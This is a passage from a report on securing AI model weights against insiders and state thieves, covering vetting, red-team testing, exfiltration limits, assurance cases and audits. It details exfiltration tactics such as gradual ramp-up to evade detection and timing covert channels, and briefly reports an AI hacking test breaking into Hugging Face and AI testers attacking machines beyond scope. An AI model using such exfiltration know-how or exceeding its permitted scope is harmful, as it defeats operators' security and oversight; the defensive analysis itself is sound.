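Close monitoring can break the law. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how much of it is feasible in California and Illinois, which have strict rules on personal data, background checks and biometrics such as fingerprints. California matters most because so many AI researchers work there. Monitoring also casts suspicion on innocent people. If a company of 1,000 has one spy, and its monitoring flags the spy and 1% of everyone else, about ten of the 11 people flagged are innocent. Each of them may lose access to their work while the company investigates. Managers will learn to ignore flags if being flagged damages people's careers.

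Hiring becomes harder as well. American security clearances are generally open only to citizens, and many leading AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. The draft doesn't yet cover how to screen non-citizens or staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. Custodians also have to accept restrictions on what they do after they leave, which will put off some of the people the company most wants.

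Keeping two custodians in the room around the clock takes 336 hours a week at each site, or more than eight full-time jobs. Ten sites would need at least 84 people, or around 100 with cover for holidays and illness. An inference site can avoid most of this staffing by leaving the room locked and empty except during scheduled work.

A research company can't do that. Every terminal on its isolated network has to be in a sealed room, and only custodians may enter those rooms unescorted. Read literally, this rule would require each of the example company's 1,000 researchers to reach the highest vetting level or work beside someone who had, so the company would need a great many custodians or escorts. The web edition ties vetting to unescorted access to the weight enclaves, so the Task Force may have a narrower rule in mind.

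Researchers who study the model's internal workings lose the most time. If review and signing took two hours per experiment, someone who normally runs 30 small experiments in an eight-hour day could run only four, one after another. Researchers could develop their methods on a weaker model outside the enclave and submit only finished programs. The company could also review a set of standard tools once and let researchers change a few settings without a new signature. An insider could misuse any of these settings, so reviewers would have to test the whole range of settings in advance.

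## Testing the facility with simulated insiders and state attackers

Testers have to find out whether the limiter and the escort rules still work when somebody attacks the limiter or lies to the escort. There is no public record of anyone doing this at a data centre designed to keep model weights from a state. Thiergart and colleagues write that the Task Force's working groups stress-tested the controls in their draft, but the groups had no building to attack. No talk at NIST's July workshop had a title about testing a finished facility, and RAND's August design still needs a prototype. A builder therefore has to borrow testing methods from other fields, mainly banking, nuclear power and government networks.

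The programme in the table starts with single devices and ends with a six-month campaign against the ten hypothetical sites. Testing the devices first saves money, because a campaign that succeeds through a faulty limiter reveals little about the staff. Before each test, a referee who works for neither the operator nor the testers writes down what counts as failure.

| Test | Where the testers start | Claim under test | What the referee measures | Failure |
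|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | With the device on a bench, plus its drawings and source code | The device does its one job whatever anyone sends it | Bytes over the limit; signals coming back through a diode; unsigned code that a chip accepts | One exception that the testers can repeat |
| Attack from outside | With customer accounts and public information | Nobody outside can run a program in the enclave | Controls passed; time to detection | An unapproved program runs in the enclave |
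| Control of the servers | With every server at one site, for 30 days | The cap holds, and nothing leaves by another route | Bytes at an independent meter; data recovered outside | Any period over its allowance, or any data that went around the cap |
| Insiders | With one employee's badge and login, later with two | Nobody can take the weights alone | Controls passed; time until a colleague reports it | One person gets the weights or their key out |
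| Physical entry | Outside the fence, with floor plans | Guards arrive before an intruder can remove or attach anything | Minutes from first alarm to the guards' arrival | A drive leaves, or a hidden device stays |
| Long campaign | Outside, with help on fixed dates | Staff stop a theft before it is complete | Data recovered outside; time to detection and disconnection | A usable copy of the weights, or their key, is outside |

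### A target that is safe to lose

The testers need dummy weights to steal, and the simplest are 2 terabytes of random numbers in the model's file format. Random numbers don't compress, so the testers have to smuggle out a full gigabyte for every gigabyte they recover. A thief could compress real weights, so the referee should count the theft as complete at 200 gigabytes, the size after tenfold compression. An operator who expects 160-fold compression would set the threshold at 12.5 gigabytes.

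A model with random weights outputs gibberish, so it can't be used to imitate normal service during the test. The enclave can instead run an openly published model of similar size, which a thief could download anyway, and store the file of random weights on the same drives under the same encryption. Part of the random file should also be loaded into the chips' protected memory, because otherwise the testers would have no reason to attack that memory.

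The random file also lets the referee settle disputes about where recovered data came from, because no other copy exists. The referee can keep a 32-byte fingerprint of each one-megabyte block in a list that takes up 64 megabytes. If every site has a different file, the referee can tell which site leaked.

The tests need a dummy encryption key too, and the facility fails as soon as the testers have it outside.

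### Devices on the bench

Governments already test devices of this kind, such as the cross-domain devices that control what passes between a classified network and a less sensitive one. Under the US National Security Agency's programme, laboratories assess these devices before agencies may install them. The devices are assessed again at the site, because staff can connect a sound device wrongly. The limiters and diodes in a weight facility need both the laboratory and the site assessment.

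In bench tests, the testers feed the limiter traffic at the full speed of the cable for weeks. They send malformed packets, cut the power at awkward moments and heat the device beyond its rated temperature. The limiter fails the test if it ever lets out more than its formula allows or passes any traffic without power. They check a diode for any signal travelling the wrong way. These devices are simple enough to test almost exhaustively, unlike an AI chip with 200 billion transistors.

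A supplier who knows which unit is going to the laboratory can send a good one, so the testers should pick units from the delivered stock. They should also repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the hardware or firmware.

### Attacks from outside

In the next test, the testers start with only what any stranger could get, which at the hypothetical facility includes as many customer accounts as they want. They may well break into the public gateway. The design allows for that but is meant to stop them from getting any further. The facility fails if they run their own program inside the enclave.

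The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs tests like this on other organisations' networks and publishes some of the results. In 2023, its team broke into a federal agency's network through a server with a known but unfixed flaw, and separately by phishing. Through the server, the team could reach only one part of the network. Through phishing, it found administrator passwords that staff had left unprotected and went on to take control of the agency's whole Windows network. The agency's defenders noticed nothing during this first phase.

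Banks have more experience with such tests than anyone else outside government. British regulators have used a programme called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. Testers attack a firm's live systems, imitating attackers who plausibly threaten that firm. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* covers 13 such tests, in which the testers most often played state groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders. They recorded 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test, where a tactic is a single step, such as stealing a password, rather than a completed attack.

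Some of the weaknesses would matter a great deal in a weight facility. Some firms were poor at detecting data leaving their networks. Testers could also open outgoing connections from unmonitored devices, which a thief could use to get around a cap on traffic through the main cable. The firms had rated their own threat intelligence work above target in every area. Threat intelligence is a narrower subject than defence, but these ratings are still a reason not to rely on an operator's assessment of itself.

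### Thirty days in control of every server

The most direct way to test a hardware cap is to hand the testers every server behind it.

At one hypothetical site, the operator removes the real weights and installs the dummy file and the open model. Recorded traffic replaces live customer traffic, because the testers could read real prompts. The testers then get full control of every server in the enclave for 30 days. They may send anything to the limiter but may not open its case. An independent meter from another manufacturer counts every byte on the cable beyond the limiter. Neither the testers nor the site's administrators can log in to the meter.

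With a daily cap of 100 gigabytes and a one-minute allowance of about 70 megabytes on top, the limiter may let out at most 3,000.07 gigabytes in the month. A quiet spell on one day could offset a large burst on another in the monthly total, so the meter records every second separately. The limiter may let out no more than about 140 megabytes in any minute and about 4.2 gigabytes in any hour.

The testers learn more by starting slowly, because if they used the whole cap from the first day, customers' answers would stop and somebody would notice at once. If they take 100 megabytes on the first day and double the amount every day, they reach the cap on day 11. By the end of that day they have taken 202 gigabytes, just over the threshold for a complete theft. They then send as much as the limiter allows for the remaining 19 days, which brings the total to about 2.1 terabytes, more than the whole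 file.

The cap can therefore hold while the testers still steal the weights. At a busy public site the cap only delays the theft, so the referee also records when the monitoring staff, who should not know about the test, first try to cut the connection. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets rules for testing financial firms, describes a method called catch-and-release, in which testers carry on after the defenders have caught them. In this test, the referee would note the time and keep the connection open so that the limiter could be tested for the full 30 days.

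If the staff raise the alarm on day 9, the testers are by then taking 25.6 gigabytes a day. That result would not establish that a thief could safely take the previous day's 12.8 gigabytes every day and finish in 16 days, because the testers stayed at that rate for only one day and each further day is another chance to catch him. To learn the daily chance of detection, the operator would have to repeat the test at fixed rates, and even rough results would be better than today's guesses.

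The meter counts bytes, so it misses information hidden in the timing of packets. At the cap, the limiter passes about 770 full-sized packets a second. If the testers can hide one bit in each gap between packets, they can send out about 8 megabytes a day. That is tiny compared with the weights, but at that rate a 256-bit key would leak in a third of a second. A limiter that releases packets at fixed intervals would remove most of this channel.

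The test should also cover radio and power-line leaks. The testers vary the servers' power use in an agreed pattern while engineers outside the walls look for that pattern with antennas and power meters. Because the engineers know the pattern, they can detect a much weaker signal than a real eavesdropper could probably use. If they find nothing, that is fairly good evidence that the shielding works, at least against instruments no better than theirs.

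### People who play the insiders

A tester with an employee's badge and login can try everything in the previous section's table of roles, one job at a time. This tests the claim that no single person can take the weights. The facility fails if a lone administrator gets the dummy key out or if a sensitive command goes through with only one approval.

The next tests should use pairs of simulated insiders. The draft design isn't guaranteed to stop two custodians who work together, so there is no obvious pass mark. The referee records how far each pair gets and how long it takes for someone to report them. The pairing of the administrator and the technician deserves the most attention because they could plausibly succeed.

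The operator can recruit real employees to secretly act for the testers. This is quick, and the employees already have a believable history. The testers could instead send someone through the company's normal hiring process, which takes months but also tests the vetting.

Some tests need only a few minutes of a colleague's time. The control team, the few managers who know about the test, can slip a harmful request in among the routine ones, such as a change to the output cap with a dull description. They could send 30 such requests over three months and count how many the second approver refuses. Even if the approver refuses all 30, the true failure rate could still be almost one in ten. The control team can also have a tester phone the helpdesk and pretend to be a custodian who has lost a login device. The Bank of England found helpdesks that did little or nothing to check who was calling.

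Testers can't blackmail staff or threaten their families. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a guide to attacking financial firms with their consent, notes that real attackers have no such moral and legal limits and may have months to prepare. An insider test therefore has to assume that someone has already been recruited, and it can't measure how many of the staff would give in to a foreign intelligence service.

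### Mock assaults

American nuclear plants have the best-documented tests of guards and walls. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock assaults at each power plant every three years. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the assaults work. Inspectors first walk around the site and play through attacks on a model of it. They design scenarios around the weaknesses they found, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. A mock adversary force with simulated weapons then tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor. A second team of guards takes part while the normal team continues to protect the plant.

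In 2025 the NRC ran 33 of these exercises and judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In the marginal case, the guards prevented the worst outcome, but the attackers had already "destroyed" some of the equipment. The NRC has a fourth category, indeterminate, for when an accident or a breakdown in control spoils the exercise. A facility that stores model weights could use all four categories. If the intruders got into the sealed room but the guards caught them before they touched a server, the result would be marginal, and the operator would have to shorten the guards' route.

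Since 2018, between zero and two exercises a year have been ineffective. This is a good record, but the guards know that an attack is coming, and unannounced tests can go very differently. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* compares one failure in 23 simulated assaults on nuclear plants in 2014 with a reported 95% failure rate when undercover testers carried mock explosives and banned weapons through American airport checkpoints. The two jobs are different, so surprise probably explains only part of the gap.

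A spy is more likely to enter a data centre as a maintenance engineer than by armed assault. The operator should therefore run some announced mock assaults, to test the five-minute response, and some unannounced visits by testers with false work orders. The unannounced visits are dangerous if the guards are armed, so someone from the control team has to be with the guards, ready to call off the test before anyone draws a weapon.

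Good guards are also little evidence that the computers are secure. Of the 61 findings from the NRC's 2025 security inspections at power plants, 41 concerned cybersecurity and three concerned access control. Nearly all 61 were of very low significance.

After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to change the programme and observe a single exercise run by the plant's operator, partly to reduce the regulatory burden. This may be acceptable for an industry with decades of results, but the operator of a new kind of facility has no such history, and under the same arrangement it would choose the attack it has to defeat.

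### Six months against the whole facility

In a campaign, which tests everything together, twenty testers have six months to get a usable copy of the dummy weights out of any of the ten sites, and almost nobody at the company knows about the test. The European Commission's rules call for at least 12 weeks of active testing and require secrecy, because staff who expect an attack are more alert than usual. The rules also require the control team to be as small as possible and encourage the authorities to assign at least two test managers to each test. AI data centres have no equivalent authority, so the operator would have to find an outside body willing to take on that role.

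Even a six-month campaign is too short for the slowest thefts to finish. A thief who takes 1 gigabyte a day from the ten sites needs 200 days to steal the compressed file and would have about 182 gigabytes when the campaign ended. The referee should therefore also record a failure if the testers, undetected, kept up a rate that would have completed the theft within the model's working life.

Testers could easily spend the whole six months at the first locked door, and the operator would learn nothing about the defences behind it. The European rules deal with this through "leg-ups", pieces of information or access that the control team gives to testers who are stuck. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) has the test plan list possible leg-ups and their deadlines in advance. It also divides the schedule into getting in, moving through the systems and getting out. A plan for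 the hypothetical facility might look like this:

| Weeks | Help for testers who have not already got this far |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | None |
| 9–14 | Control of the public gateway |
| 15–20 | One cooperating insider at each of two sites |
| 21–26 | Control of the servers at one site |

The referee reports each result together with the help that led to it. A theft in week 24, after three leg-ups, means that the last line of defence failed, whereas a theft in week 5 means that all of them failed.

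The ECB advises against leg-ups that hand over the target or switch off security controls. Giving testers the servers comes close to this, since it bypasses every control meant to protect the servers. It is acceptable here because the exercise tests the remaining controls, the limiter and the monitoring staff.

A European bank test needs at least three scenarios that together cover stolen information, corrupted data and interrupted service. One may be an invented attack that nobody has yet seen in use. A campaign aimed only at stealing the weights covers only stolen information. For a little extra money, the testers could also try to replace an approved program with their own, which would show whether a saboteur could do the same.

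The hardest choice is whether to run the campaign where the real weights are. The regulators have banks tested on live systems because a copy never behaves quite like the original, and they accept the risk of crashes, damage and disclosed data. A bank can recover from most of these, but an AI company can't get its weights back once they leak. A reasonable compromise is to run one site on the open model without telling its staff, and send its customers' requests to the other nine sites. At those nine, the testers would have to stop at the edge of the enclave.

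Defenders sometimes catch the testers early. If the test can't otherwise continue, the rules let testers and defenders work together openly for a limited time, with the test manager's approval. The ECB (2025) lets this time count towards the 12 weeks. Afterwards, both sides replay the attack step by step. At a weight facility, the replay would show whether staff missed the theft because no instrument recorded it or because nobody read the record. A missing record calls for new equipment, while an unread one may need only a different shift pattern.

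### Ten person-years against 2,000

Twenty testers working for six months put in 10 person-years. The 1,000 people behind a top-priority state operation would put in 2,000 person-years over two years, 200 times as much.

Giving the testers access narrows the gap because it saves them work that a state would have to do. If, for illustration, the state's people spend 90% of their time getting from the internet to the servers, they have 200 person-years left for getting the weights out. Testers who start with access to the servers can spend all 10 of their person-years on that task, so the ratio of state effort to tester effort falls from 200 to 20. If source code, drawings and interviews with the engineers make the testers twice as productive, it falls to 10. No published figure exists for either saving.

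A state may know of flaws in the facility's software that nobody else has found. The control team can simulate this by secretly planting a flaw in one of the programs and telling the testers about it. The test then shows whether the other defences hold when an attacker uses a flaw the defenders don't know about. The team can test the inspectors in the same way by putting an altered part among the spares.

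Planted faults can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose the control team hides 20 faults, and the testers find 15 of them along with nine previously unknown real ones. They found three quarters of the planted faults, so they may have found three quarters of the real ones too. That would mean there are 12 real faults, of which three remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. It is probably too low, because faults that survive years of review tend to be the obscure ones that a state attacker looks for.

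Giving testers access to the facility, or letting them pretend to have an unknown flaw in a server, doesn't reproduce an attacker whose methods are years ahead of public knowledge. Testers can't use a kind of attack they have never imagined, or spend a decade placing people at a chip factory. Tests that begin with access also don't show how hard it is to get in. A state might still be able to enter the facility in a week even if its servers withstand every one of these tests, so the programme also needs tests that start from outside.

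An operator with a limited budget learns the most by giving the testers nearly everything and asking them a narrow question. Ten person-years is plenty of time to attack a limiter that engineers can examine completely, but very little to attack a company of several thousand people.

### AI systems as testers

AI agents could supply much of the missing labour. A thousand agents running day and night for six months would work 4.4 million hours, about as many as 2,400 people work in a year. But copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so a thousand of them are much less useful than a thousand different experts.

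It is uncertain how well AI agents would do against an enclave that runs only a few signed programs, and their performance may change from one model to the next. An operator should therefore repeat its AI tests whenever a much stronger model appears.

AI agents would suit the repetitive digital work. They could read all the source code for the key server, send millions of malformed messages to the gateway and compare every machine's settings with the approved list each night. That would leave human testers more time to test the building and its staff, which involves things agents can't do, such as climbing a fence or befriending a technician.

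A company should be cautious about testing the facility with the same model that the enclave will hold. The model's logs would then describe the facility's weaknesses, and those logs might later become training data. An older model, or one from another company, would avoid this problem but be somewhat less skilled.

### Containing the test

An AI agent told to steal a file might attack any machine that seems to provide access to it, including one that belongs to another company. Agents also work faster than people, so they could do the damage before anyone supervising the test noticed.

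AI testers therefore need an enclave of their own. They should attack a complete copy of the gateway on a network with no route to the internet, and human testers can then try the most promising methods on the real gateway. Before any AI tester starts, engineers should run a simple program that tries every way out of the test network. Someone outside that network needs a switch that cuts the network's power. The 30-day test can take place in the facility itself, but the cable beyond the meter should end at a recording machine instead of the internet.

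Human testers also need limits. The operator's permission doesn't cover its suppliers, customers or landlord, so each of them has to agree in writing before the testers access its systems. Every tester carries a letter that the guards can check with the control team.

After six months, 20 testers know how the facility works and where it is weakest. That also makes them targets for foreign intelligence services, since any one of them could reveal more than most employees could. They should go through the same vetting as custodians, and their notes should stay on an isolated network. At least some of them should come from outside the company. European banks that use their own testers must bring in external ones for every third test, and must always use an outside firm to study likely attackers.

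When the test ends, the referee checks off every account, tool and planted fault as staff remove it. In another of CISA's published tests, at an American critical infrastructure organisation, the team failed to get in by phishing but succeeded through a hidden access program that earlier security testers had left on a server.

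## Building a record of resisted attacks and sharing it

A facility that passes all of these tests has a record of failed attacks. Its owner will want to use this record to persuade customers, insurers and governments that the weights are safe, but the record supports a weaker claim than most people would expect.

### What a run of failed attacks proves

Let p be the chance that an attack of a particular kind succeeds. If n such attacks are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot rule out is the 95% upper bound:

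p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After one failed attack, the upper bound on an attack's chance of success is 95% (at 95% confidence), which rules out almost nothing. The bound falls to 26% after ten failed attacks, just under 10% after 30, about 5% after 59 and 1% after 299.

An operator can run 59 short tests, such as sending an approver a harmful request, but 59 six-month campaigns run one after another would take almost 30 years and 590 person-years of testers' work. A company that ran two campaigns a year for five years and defeated them all could claim only that such a campaign has at most a 26% chance of success. Even a 5% chance is high if the attacker can keep trying, since ten independent attempts would have a 40% chance of at least one success.

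If one of 59 attacks succeeds, the bound rises to about 8%, and the company needs 93 tests in total, with no further successes, to bring it back to 5%. If the company repairs the flaw, a strict referee will restart the count, because the earlier attacks were on the facility as it was before the repair.

Real tests also aren't independent, because they share testers, tools and ideas. A team that overlooks the management network in its first campaign will probably overlook it in the second. The ten hypothetical sites share a design as well, so a flaw that testers miss at one is probably present at the others. A rough correction replaces n with

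n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results, from 0 for independent tests to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is only 0.1, 59 tests are worth about nine, and the bound rises from 5% to 29%. Nobody has measured ρ for attacks on data centres. Hiring a different team for each campaign should lower it.

The bound applies only to attackers with the skill, time and access that the testers had. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the facility has a flaw a state could exploit but the testers could not. Failed attacks by those testers would not reduce that 10%, however many they made.

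Records of real attacks also omit any attack the operator doesn't notice. Suppose a facility suffers 25 attacks, stops 20 of them and never notices the five that succeed. Its log shows 20 attacks, all of them stopped. The formula then gives an upper bound of 14% on the attackers' success rate, which was actually 20%. Tests with dummy weights largely avoid this problem because the referee can see what the testers recovered, but a tester working for a foreign state could still keep a successful method to himself.

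An organisation may know little about its own systems. In the summer of 2026, during a test of hacking ability, a system using OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked it to the test. Until then, OpenAI could have reported in good faith that the test had caused no trouble.

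### Making an assurance case

Resisted attacks alone can't establish that the weights are safe, so the operator needs other evidence and a way to combine it. An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and lists the assumptions behind each step. Engineers write assurance cases for nuclear plants and railways. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) outlines the principles of assurance for computer systems that pose significant risks.

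The claim has to be narrow enough for someone to prove it wrong. For the hypothetical facility, the claim might be that a thief who controls every server at one site can't send out a usable copy of the weights before staff disconnect the site. Four things must then be true.

| What must be true | Best evidence | Assumption most likely to fail | Check again when |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outgoing data passes through the limiter | Inspection of opened machines; radio and power-line measurements | Nobody has added a cable or transmitter since | Staff install or repair equipment |
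| The limiter never exceeds its allowance | Mathematical proof; bench tests; independent meter | The device matches its drawings, and its clock is right | The supplier changes the hardware or firmware |
| A usable copy takes up at least 200 gigabytes | Published compression experiments | Nobody has a better method | The model or its storage format changes, or someone finds a better method |
| Staff disconnect the site before 200 gigabytes have left | Simulated thefts at several speeds | A real theft looks like a simulated one | The staff, the monitoring tools or the customers' traffic changes |

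The third row has the weakest evidence, and a red team can do little to check it. If a state can shrink the model 160-fold, a usable copy takes up 12.5 gigabytes and can leave the data centre in three hours, so the claim would probably be false even if the limiter worked perfectly.

Small doubts also add up, so if the operator is 95% sure of each row, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. The operator can reduce the doubt about a row by adding a different kind of evidence. A proof, a bench test and a meter reading would each have to go wrong in a different way for all three to miss the same fault in the limiter.

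### What a proof can add

The limiter is a good candidate for formal verification because the claim to prove is short. The claim is that in any period of length t, the device sends at most b + r × t bytes, where b is the maximum allowance and r is the rate at which the allowance grows. A formal proof would establish this for the device's actual program or circuit, and a computer would check every step.

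Such a proof covers every possible sequence of packets, whereas testers can try only some. *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* argues that proofs can therefore block attacks that nobody anticipated. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests two uses for proofs that would suit a weight facility: guaranteeing a limit on uploads and guaranteeing that audit logs are complete.

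However, a proof only shows that a program meets its specification. *Beliefs about Formal Methods and AI Safety* stresses that a proof doesn't show that the specification matches the world. If the limiter's clock runs twice as fast as it should, the device will let out twice as much data as the operator intended, and the proof will still be correct. An independent meter with its own clock would catch this fault. The proof also doesn't rule out a second cable, which only an inspection would find.

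Proofs have protected real systems. CSIAC, a US defence information centre, cites HACMS, a programme in which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA showed that formal methods could secure military systems. In one of its best-known tests, a red team that already controlled one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not break into the parts that flew it. The hypothetical facility's 30-day test is similar, since it gives testers control of the servers to see whether the limiter holds.

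The main obstacle is scale. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project, conceived and funded by RAND, to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program for encrypted network links, as it runs in Linux. The core of Linux has tens of millions of lines. The project will use AI to help write the proofs, in the hope of finishing much faster than people could by hand.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a more ambitious British-funded project called Keystone. The project, which has collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, aims to build software for serving language models, with machine-checked proofs of its key properties. One danger it addresses is a failure to separate customers who share a chip. According to the call for proposals that funded it, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a separate program can check a proof no matter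 who or what wrote it.

For now, a builder can reasonably plan to prove the limiter, the key server's rules and perhaps the log, and rely on tests and inspections for the rest. RAND's August design similarly uses formal methods for the components that need the highest assurance. If Keystone succeeds, a builder could also plan to prove the program that handles the decrypted weights.

### Opening in stages

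An assurance case written before opening day depends on guesses about traffic, false alarms and staff behaviour. The operator can check these guesses by opening gradually, starting with targets whose loss it could tolerate. At the hypothetical facility, one site carries 1% of the total traffic at a tenth of its capacity and 10% at full capacity. The table gives the time a thief would need to steal the compressed file at the full cap, assuming for simplicity that the older model is the same size as the current one.

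| Stage | Model in the enclave | Customers' traffic | Daily cap | Time to steal the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dummy weights and an open model | None; recorded requests only | 100 gigabytes | Nothing of value to steal |
| 2 | Older model | 1%, at one site | 10 gigabytes | 20 days |
| 3 | Older model | 10%, at one site | 100 gigabytes | 2 days |
| 4 | Current model | 1%, at one site | 10 gigabytes | 20 days |
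| 5 | Current model | 10%, at one site | 100 gigabytes | 2 days |
| 6 | Current model | 100%, at ten sites | 100 gigabytes per site | 2 days from one site, or 4.8 hours from all ten |

The low cap gives staff the most time to react when they have the least experience. The cap goes back down at stage 4 because the current model is worth far more to a thief. A quiet period with the older model is good evidence about false alarms and repair visits, but weak evidence about attacks by states, which may not use their best methods on a model they don't want.

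Moving slowly has a serious drawback if ordinary data centres serve the current model to everyone else during stages 4 and 5, because a thief has longer to steal one of those copies instead. The best solution is to start with a new model that has never left secure sites and let only a few customers use it at first. The company loses some income, but it never has to protect a copy of the new model in an ordinary building.

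The conditions for moving up should be in writing before each stage begins. For the hypothetical facility, reasonable ones would be:

- The independent meter has never recorded more than the limiter's allowance.
- Staff have caught 30 simulated thefts out of 30 before the equivalent of 200 gigabytes had left, which puts the upper bound on their miss rate just under 10%.
- Nobody has switched off an alarm because it went off too often.
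- The site has been through a software release, a failed part, an outage and a change of shift pattern.
- No known flaw would let a thief get around the cap, and every entry in the signing log has an explanation.

Once real weights are on the site, the control team should simulate thefts by sending random data from a separate machine that can't read the weights, because a real thief could use a program that smuggles data out of the enclave. Someone outside the sales department should decide whether the facility has met the conditions, and the outside referee should have to agree.

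### Retesting and stepping back

A test result describes the facility as it was on the day of the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every audit finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one stops being true. It also proposes combining periodic deep reviews with reviews after major changes and incidents, and using automatic monitoring for things that change quickly, such as machines' settings.

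The last column of the assurance table applies this rule. If the supplier updates the limiter's firmware, the second row lapses and the bench tests have to be repeated, but the staff don't need another round of simulated thefts. Without such a table, the operator would have to repeat every test after each change or guess which ones to skip, and most operators would probably guess.

Some test results go out of date even when nothing at the site has changed. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) warns that AI is shortening the time attackers need. A review that found no flaws in the key server last year is weaker evidence once a new model can find flaws that reviewers missed. Outside events such as the release of a much stronger AI model, a newly published attack on the same chips or a better way to compress weights should therefore trigger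 retests too. The facility should still face a full campaign at regular intervals without any of these triggers, because its staff will have changed.

The operator also needs to decide in advance when to scale back the site's operation. If outgoing data rises without explanation, the operator might cut the cap to a tenth of its current level while staff investigate. If a custodian turns out to be working for someone else, the operator might replace the current model with the older one. If the meter shows that the limiter has failed, staff should disconnect the site and erase the key to the weights, which leaves only encrypted files on the drives. One person on duty should be able to take any of these steps alone. Raising the cap again, restoring the newer model or reconnecting the site should require the same approvals as the first time.

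When the company steps back, it should move customers to the older model, even though they will get worse answers until the investigation ends. If it instead moved them to an ordinary data centre running the current model, a false alarm would make the weights easier to steal, and an attacker who knew this could set off alarms on purpose.

### Who gets to see the record

A company can share its results in several ways, which differ mainly in who can check them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report, recommended outside audits, red-team exercises, bounties and incident sharing for AI in general.

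| Method | Who sees the details | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Nobody outside the company | Anyone can read it and hold the company to it | The company chooses what to include |
| Full report to vetted peers | Security staff at a few other companies | Readers can spot errors and reuse the design | The readers are competitors, and spies may work for them |
| Classified report | Cleared officials | It can cover real attackers' methods | Outsiders learn only the verdict, if that |
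| Independent audit | The auditors, the board and perhaps a regulator | Someone with less at stake has checked the evidence | The auditors depend on the access they get, and often on the company's fees |
| Incident exchange | Members and perhaps a government | It covers what real attackers tried | Members may stay silent about embarrassing cases |
| Bug bounty | Anyone who wants to look for flaws | It attracts people with many different methods | It works only for parts that strangers can study |

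Banks and government agencies already publish useful summaries of security tests. The Bank of England combines the results of many tests, and CISA doesn't name the organisations it attacks in its tests. Neither method would keep the first secure AI data centre anonymous, because readers would know which building the summary described.

Public summaries also make it easy to report results selectively. Suppose a company runs five tests and the testers have an even chance of winning each one. The company then has a 97% chance of winning at least once and having a result to advertise. To prevent selective reporting, it can number its tests and publish a 32-byte fingerprint of each plan before the test begins. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the plan, but it stops the company from later changing the plan or pretending that the test never happened. The numbering lets readers see if a result is missing.

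Classified reports have the opposite problem, because outsiders can't check them. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises Executive Order 14409, under which the American government uses a secret benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers. The paper objects that no outside party with the right expertise can catch errors, and that the order's "trusted partners" have no established criteria to meet. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors. Although the benchmark is for models, a secret verdict on a data centre would be just as hard to check.

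Sharing incidents would correct some of the bias in each company's own log, because one company may recognise an attack that another has missed. IAPS recommends that AI companies share near misses as well as breaches with governments, which could send back declassified intelligence about attackers. Most AI companies have no duty to report. IAPS cites a significant breach in 2023 that OpenAI chose not to report to the authorities because it believed the attacker was acting alone, without links to a foreign government. That belief may have been correct, but a company by itself is poorly placed to rule out the involvement of a foreign intelligence service.

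### Independent audits in 2026

Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed proposal for outside audits of AI companies, and it explicitly covers model theft. They define four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible.

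Audits of a secure data centre are limited because an auditor could inspect nine sites, find them all as described, and never learn of a tenth copy of the weights. The physical parts are easier to check, since an auditor can choose which limiter to test, bring their own meter and watch staff open a server. An audit of the building could therefore be more convincing than an audit of the whole company, provided the auditor states in the report which one they did.

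The other difficulty is keeping auditors independent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also want standard contracts, so companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from more audits, though this doesn't make their safeguards less sensible.

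The law still requires much less. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to report certain serious incidents. It has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's logic as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The paper concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for assessing companies and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

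The law's definition of a reportable incident covers theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If a spy copied a model and kept the copy secret, the theft would not meet that condition, so a company that discovered it would apparently have no duty under this part of the law to tell anyone.

OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that relies heavily on third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) responds that the duties listed in the proposal have to be carried out in sequence, and that the early steps are missing. Auditing a weight facility requires at least an agreed standard and people qualified to apply it, and neither is ready.

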